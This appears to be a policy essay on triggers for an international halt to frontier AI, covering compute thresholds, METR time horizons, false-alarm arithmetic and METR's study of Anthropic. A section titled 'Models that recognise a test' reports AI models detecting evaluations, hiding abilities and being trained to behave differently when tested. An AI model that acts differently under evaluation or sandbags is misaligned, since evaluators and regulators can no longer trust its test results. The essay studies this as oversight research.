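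The amount of compute used to train a model is hard to dispute, because authorities can count calculations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites both the EU's threshold and one of 10²⁶ calculations in a now-revoked American executive order. It points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides models sharply into two groups. The greater difficulty is that the relation between compute and danger keeps changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the compute for pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, as its example of how a proxy can go wrong. The MIRI draft treaty assumes that what a given amount of compute can achieve triples each year, as if a tonne of CFC-11 destroyed three times as much ozone every year.

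Tests of what models can do measure the danger more directly, but they soon become less useful. A test no longer distinguishes between leading models once most of them score near the maximum, and developers can train their models to do well on a test they know. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that such tests are an unreliable basis for rules, because two systems with the same score may pose quite different risks.

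The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon published by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works alone. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

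Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizons of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

Like chlorine loading, the time horizon is a single number that anyone can follow over time, but it has two weaknesses as a trigger. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a long horizon does not show that a model could help someone make a pathogen or resist its developer's control. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although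 both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does, so none can show how much better one model is than another.

A trigger does not strictly need a scale with equal steps, because the parties could choose one point on the scale, as long as they agreed on what models beyond that point could do. The gap between what a model is able to do and the harm it causes is a more serious problem.

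*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers the best answer to that objection. It proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, estimated by comparing what criminals would achieve with and without a model. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks on hospitals a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage. If a model raised the success rate to 3%, it would add ten successful attacks and $100 million of expected harm a year. The estimate can also reflect how a company releases its model, since a model that anyone can download is harder to control than one behind safeguards.

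This would give different risks a common unit, much as the Montreal Protocol's weights did for different chemicals. But when the paper applied the method to biological weapons, it found too little evidence to support a number. The method is therefore weakest for one of the risks most likely to justify a halt.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a chlorine atom, might behave differently when it is being measured. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked the models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

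Tests can understate or overstate the danger a model poses. A model might hide an ability, as the UN AI Panel warned, or it might behave badly because it has detected that the situation is simulated. A company could therefore challenge an alarming result as an artefact of the test, and a rival government could challenge a reassuring one on the same grounds.

Recognising a test does not always change how a model behaves. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' remarks about being tested have little effect on their behaviour. It also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. This suggests that inspectors with access to a model's internals could at least sometimes correct for such differences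 in behaviour.

Some evaluators cannot yet provide the findings that a treaty trigger would need. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. A halt protocol would have to specify what happens when assessors cannot reach a finding. If it required no action, a model that is good at recognising tests would escape the trigger.

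### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose 5% of the models that a panel assesses are dangerous. Its test catches 80% of them, but also wrongly flags 10% of the models that are not dangerous. These numbers are invented, and the test they describe is fairly good. For every 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not dangerous | 95 | 855 | 950 |
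| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, about 30%, are dangerous. Most alarms are false because harmless models far outnumber dangerous ones. The share of flagged models that are dangerous would fall to about 7% if only 1% of all models were dangerous, and rise to 67% if 20% were. Nobody knows what percentage of real AI models are dangerous, so a panel could not say with much confidence how likely an alarm was to be right.

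An automatic trigger would turn all 135 flags into halts. That might be tolerable if each flag stopped only the model concerned. But suppose one flag stopped the whole industry. If the panel assessed 20 models a year and its errors were independent, there would be an 88% chance of a false alarm within a year even if none of the models was dangerous. Companies would expect the halt to begin almost at once, and few governments that host them would sign.

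A review trigger could use the same test more cautiously by following each flag with a second test. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 32 dangerous models and 9 or 10 harmless ones would fail both. About 77% of the models that failed both would then be dangerous, but the panel would miss 18 dangerous models instead of 10. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because a model that recognised one test might also recognise the other.

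The better approach depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *L* be the harm from letting a dangerous model through, divided by the harm from a needless halt. The table gives the total harm under each of four policies for 1,000 models, counting each needless halt as 1.

| Policy | *L* = 2 | *L* = 20 | *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never halt | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Halt on the first flag | 115 | 295 | 1,095 |
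| Halt only if a second test agrees | 46 | 370 | 1,810 |
| Halt every model | 950 | 950 | 950 |

The second test is worth having if *L* is below about 11. Above that, halting on the first flag has a lower expected loss. Above about 86, banning every model has the lowest expected loss, because even the cleared models are too risky to allow. People who expect a bad outcome to be catastrophic can therefore accept the same test results as everyone else and still prefer a ban.

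The ratio also depends on the size of the halt. A two-week pause for one model costs little if it turns out to be needless, so acting quickly on weak evidence is reasonable. Closing a whole industry for years is so expensive that the parties would want much stronger evidence first.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate how much testing a clean result requires. A regulator who thinks a model is as likely to be unsafe as safe, and who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay, would need at least 915 tests without a failure to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100. To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, they would need 92,097, which the paper describes as beyond current practice. Testers can therefore rule out common failures much more easily than rare ones, even though a single rare failure could be the disaster the treaty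 is meant to prevent.

Drafters should publish the expected share of false alarms alongside any trigger, because lawmakers have got this arithmetic wrong before. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) criticises European legislators and judges for approving the screening of air passengers without addressing the large number of innocent people that even a very accurate system would flag.

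### A year's delay at the current rate of progress

The Montreal Protocol's two six-month waiting periods for an adjustment add up to 12 months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow in that time by a factor of

2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

The time horizon of the best public models would grow from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. The finding that started the procedure would therefore describe models far less capable than those in use when the halt began, although a tenfold longer time horizon does not make a model ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

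| Delay | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|
| Two weeks, about the time METR needs to test one model | 1.1 times |
| 30 days, the window in the default-measure example | 1.2 times |
| Six weeks, about the time the UN AI Panel took to write its first report | 1.3 times |
| 12 months, for notice and entry into force under the Montreal Protocol | 10 times |
| Two years, from the 2026 ozone assessment's cutoff for papers to a possible binding limit | About 100 times |

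The last figure assumes the trend continues for two years, which it may not. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, put the growth at about tenfold a year but predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by November. At METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months, a year's delay would mean a little over a threefold increase.

An AI protocol could move faster than the ozone timetable, however, because most of the delay in that timetable has little to do with science. A standing panel could test each new model as it appeared. An emergency vote, or a measure that takes effect by default, would then remove most of the remaining wait. The panel could also issue interim findings with limited effects, such as a 30-day pause on one model, which would lapse unless a fuller assessment confirmed the danger.

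Drafters could allow for any remaining delay by setting the trigger below the dangerous level. If the level doubles every *T* months and the procedure takes *D* months, the trigger should be the dangerous level divided by 2^(D/T). A 12-month procedure would require a trigger at about a tenth of the dangerous level, and a 30-day procedure one at a little over 80%. A slow procedure would make the parties halt development much earlier, on evidence from much weaker models, so governments that want to avoid needless halts have a reason to support a fast one.

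### What METR could and could not publish about Anthropic

A few companies hold most of the evidence on frontier AI. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that assessors who rely on peer-reviewed research miss the most recent information, but that if they ask companies for it, commercial interests could influence what they receive.

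METR's study of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a good test of what voluntary access can achieve. The study examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, holding about 15 interviews and studying internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

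METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main published measure, a combined index of test scores, had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

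The public cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

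The study also showed why outside access is valuable. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where it considered an overall speedup of more than a factor of 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. Without access to unpublished material, METR would have had a much weaker basis for these criticisms.

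If a treaty had triggered a halt when AI doubled a company's rate of progress, even good access would not have settled whether the threshold had been reached, because METR's best estimate was at the threshold and its confidence interval extended well to both sides. A government that opposed the halt could have pointed to the low end of the range, while a government that wanted the halt could not have published the strongest evidence.

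A treaty could improve on this by making access compulsory. Inspectors could see everything, publish only their conclusions, and let cleared experts from other parties check the evidence at the company's offices. International nuclear inspectors already protect commercial and military secrets in a similar way. But Anthropic's reason for the redactions would matter more, since the cleared experts might come from a country whose companies were trying to catch up. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so inspectors who saw it could still disagree.

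Staffing would also be a constraint. METR spent eleven weeks on one question at one company, and at the current rate time horizons grow by more than 60% in that time. A panel covering every frontier developer would need several such teams working all year.

### How far the experts disagree

Experts drew very different conclusions from METR's report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes it as a sign that AI may soon improve itself without human help, which he thinks would probably kill everyone. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the report as meaning that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers it strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence,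 because a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow it down.

Others doubt that the tests reflect real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's own results support part of this criticism. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

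The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagree more fundamentally with the case for a halt. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests. They expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They accept that slowing change can buy time, but criticise those who treat slower progress as the main way to keep society safe. They would prioritise resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI that is already widely available.

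These experts agree most about what models can do on well-defined tasks. They disagree about whether that ability carries over to messier work, whether it would lead to a catastrophe, and whether a halt is the right response. An assessment panel is therefore more likely to reach consensus on a narrow question, such as whether a model can carry out a specified cyberattack without help, than on the probability of a catastrophe. Kapoor and his co-authors could endorse a finding that a model can do this and still oppose a halt.

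The ozone record suggests that experts need not agree on everything. Governments set the 1987 limits while most scientists still thought the Antarctic hole might have natural causes, and they set a phase-out date for halons although the technical experts were divided. Drafters of an AI treaty could ask the panel only the narrow question and negotiate the response themselves. They could also let a third of the panel order further tests but require two-thirds for a pause.

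Tying a halt to a certain level of AI ability moves the hardest dispute to the negotiations without resolving it. Governments that agree to such a trigger have already decided that this level is too dangerous, and experts do not agree that it is. In the ozone talks, the dispute was over how much damage CFCs would do, but nobody doubted that cutting CFC emissions would reduce it. With AI, there is also dispute over whether a halt would reduce the danger.

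### Would a trigger corrupt the assessment?

Yoshua Bengio kept recommendations out of the UN AI Panel's report because he thought they would politicise its work. A finding that triggered a halt would have far greater consequences than a recommendation, so the panel would presumably face more pressure.

Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC, whose summaries governments approve line by line, of making climate predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise. They consider this danger greatest where uncertainty is high, such as in estimating how likely a future scenario is. They recommend two separate reports. Governments would help to write a broad UN assessment, which would earn political acceptance, and independent scientists would write an annual report on advanced AI, which could be quick and blunt. A single finding used as a trigger would need to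 be politically accepted as well as quick and blunt.

Cases where a finding has direct legal effects are more worrying. The US Endangered Species Act protects a species once officials list it as endangered or threatened, and it requires them to base that decision on scientific evidence alone. In 2007 investigators found that a political appointee at the Interior Department had altered scientists' reports. The government later announced it would revise seven of the eight decisions it had reviewed.

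A government can also try to stop the experts from reaching a finding. The international system for monitoring hunger uses set thresholds for food shortages, malnutrition and deaths to determine whether an area is in famine. A famine finding is not binding, but it embarrasses those responsible. In December 2024 Sudan's government suspended its participation in the system the day before experts reported famine in at least five areas. The experts published the finding anyway because they had enough data from other sources, which an AI panel that depended on one company's data would lack.

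The ozone panels are the best example of experts informing high-stakes limits without much dispute over their findings. Those findings influenced limits worth billions of dollars, yet Parson writes in Issues in Science and Technology that participants seldom disputed the conclusions of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), and called them too timid about as often as too bold. He attributes much of the first technology panel's success to its freedom to choose its members and write its reports with little political oversight. But no ozone finding changed a limit automatically. Governments that disliked a finding could still argue about the response, which gave them less reason to attack the experts.

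Drafters could keep some of that protection. If the treaty fixed the test and the passing score beforehand, officials would have little wording to soften. Experts could serve a single long term, so that no government could threaten to deny them reappointment, and the panel could publish its votes and minority views. A two-stage trigger, in which a warning only obliged inspectors to test a model, would help most, because the panel's members could be candid without feeling personally responsible for closing an industry.

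### What a technology panel could study without a substitute

TEAP's main question was how soon industry could replace a chemical. Frontier AI has no ready substitute, so a technology panel for AI would need different questions, for example:

- How much of the expected benefit in medicine, science and business could people get from existing models, or from specialised systems that pose little danger?
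- Which safeguards work well enough for some development to continue, and what do they cost?
- How reliably can inspectors detect a banned training run, and what changes to chips or data centres would help?
- What could data centres built for training do during a halt?
- How quickly could society protect itself, for instance by repairing software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA?

The first question is the closest to TEAP's work. If existing models could deliver most of the benefit, a halt would sacrifice less, and governments might accept one on weaker evidence. In the error example, this means a higher *L*. The last question follows from the emphasis Kapoor and his co-authors place on resilience. Better protection would reduce the harm that a model with given abilities could do, so the level of ability at which a halt made sense would rise over time.

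Companies would probably help answer some of these questions. A ratified halt protocol could give them a reason to take part, as the 50% cut in CFCs did for TEAP's engineers. It could do so even before a halt began, because a developer with good safeguards would want the panel to know about them.

Parson sees another opportunity in industries with a few large producers and high barriers to entry. In these industries, the first firm to adopt a costly measure loses business to the others, but if all the firms adopt it together, each loses little. Frontier AI fits that description, and some of its leaders already want to slow down. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so. A panel protected from antitrust law could let competitors work out common safeguards that none of them would adopt alone.

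This reasoning applies better to safeguards than to a halt. Parson assumes in his example that the measure is cheap once everyone adopts it, but a halt would be expensive even if it treated every company alike. Companies that depend on AI without developing it, such as banks and software firms, would lose less from a halt and could judge whether existing models met their needs. But they know little about how developers train those models, so they could not replace the developers' engineers on questions about safeguards.

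AI developers' engineers would have the most reason to hold back when a finding could stop their own company's model but not a rival's, as TEAP's experts did when particular firms had much to gain or lose. A technology panel for AI would therefore do better to work on problems the companies share, such as how to verify a halt or test a safeguard, and leave judgments about individual models to inspectors with a legal right to the data.
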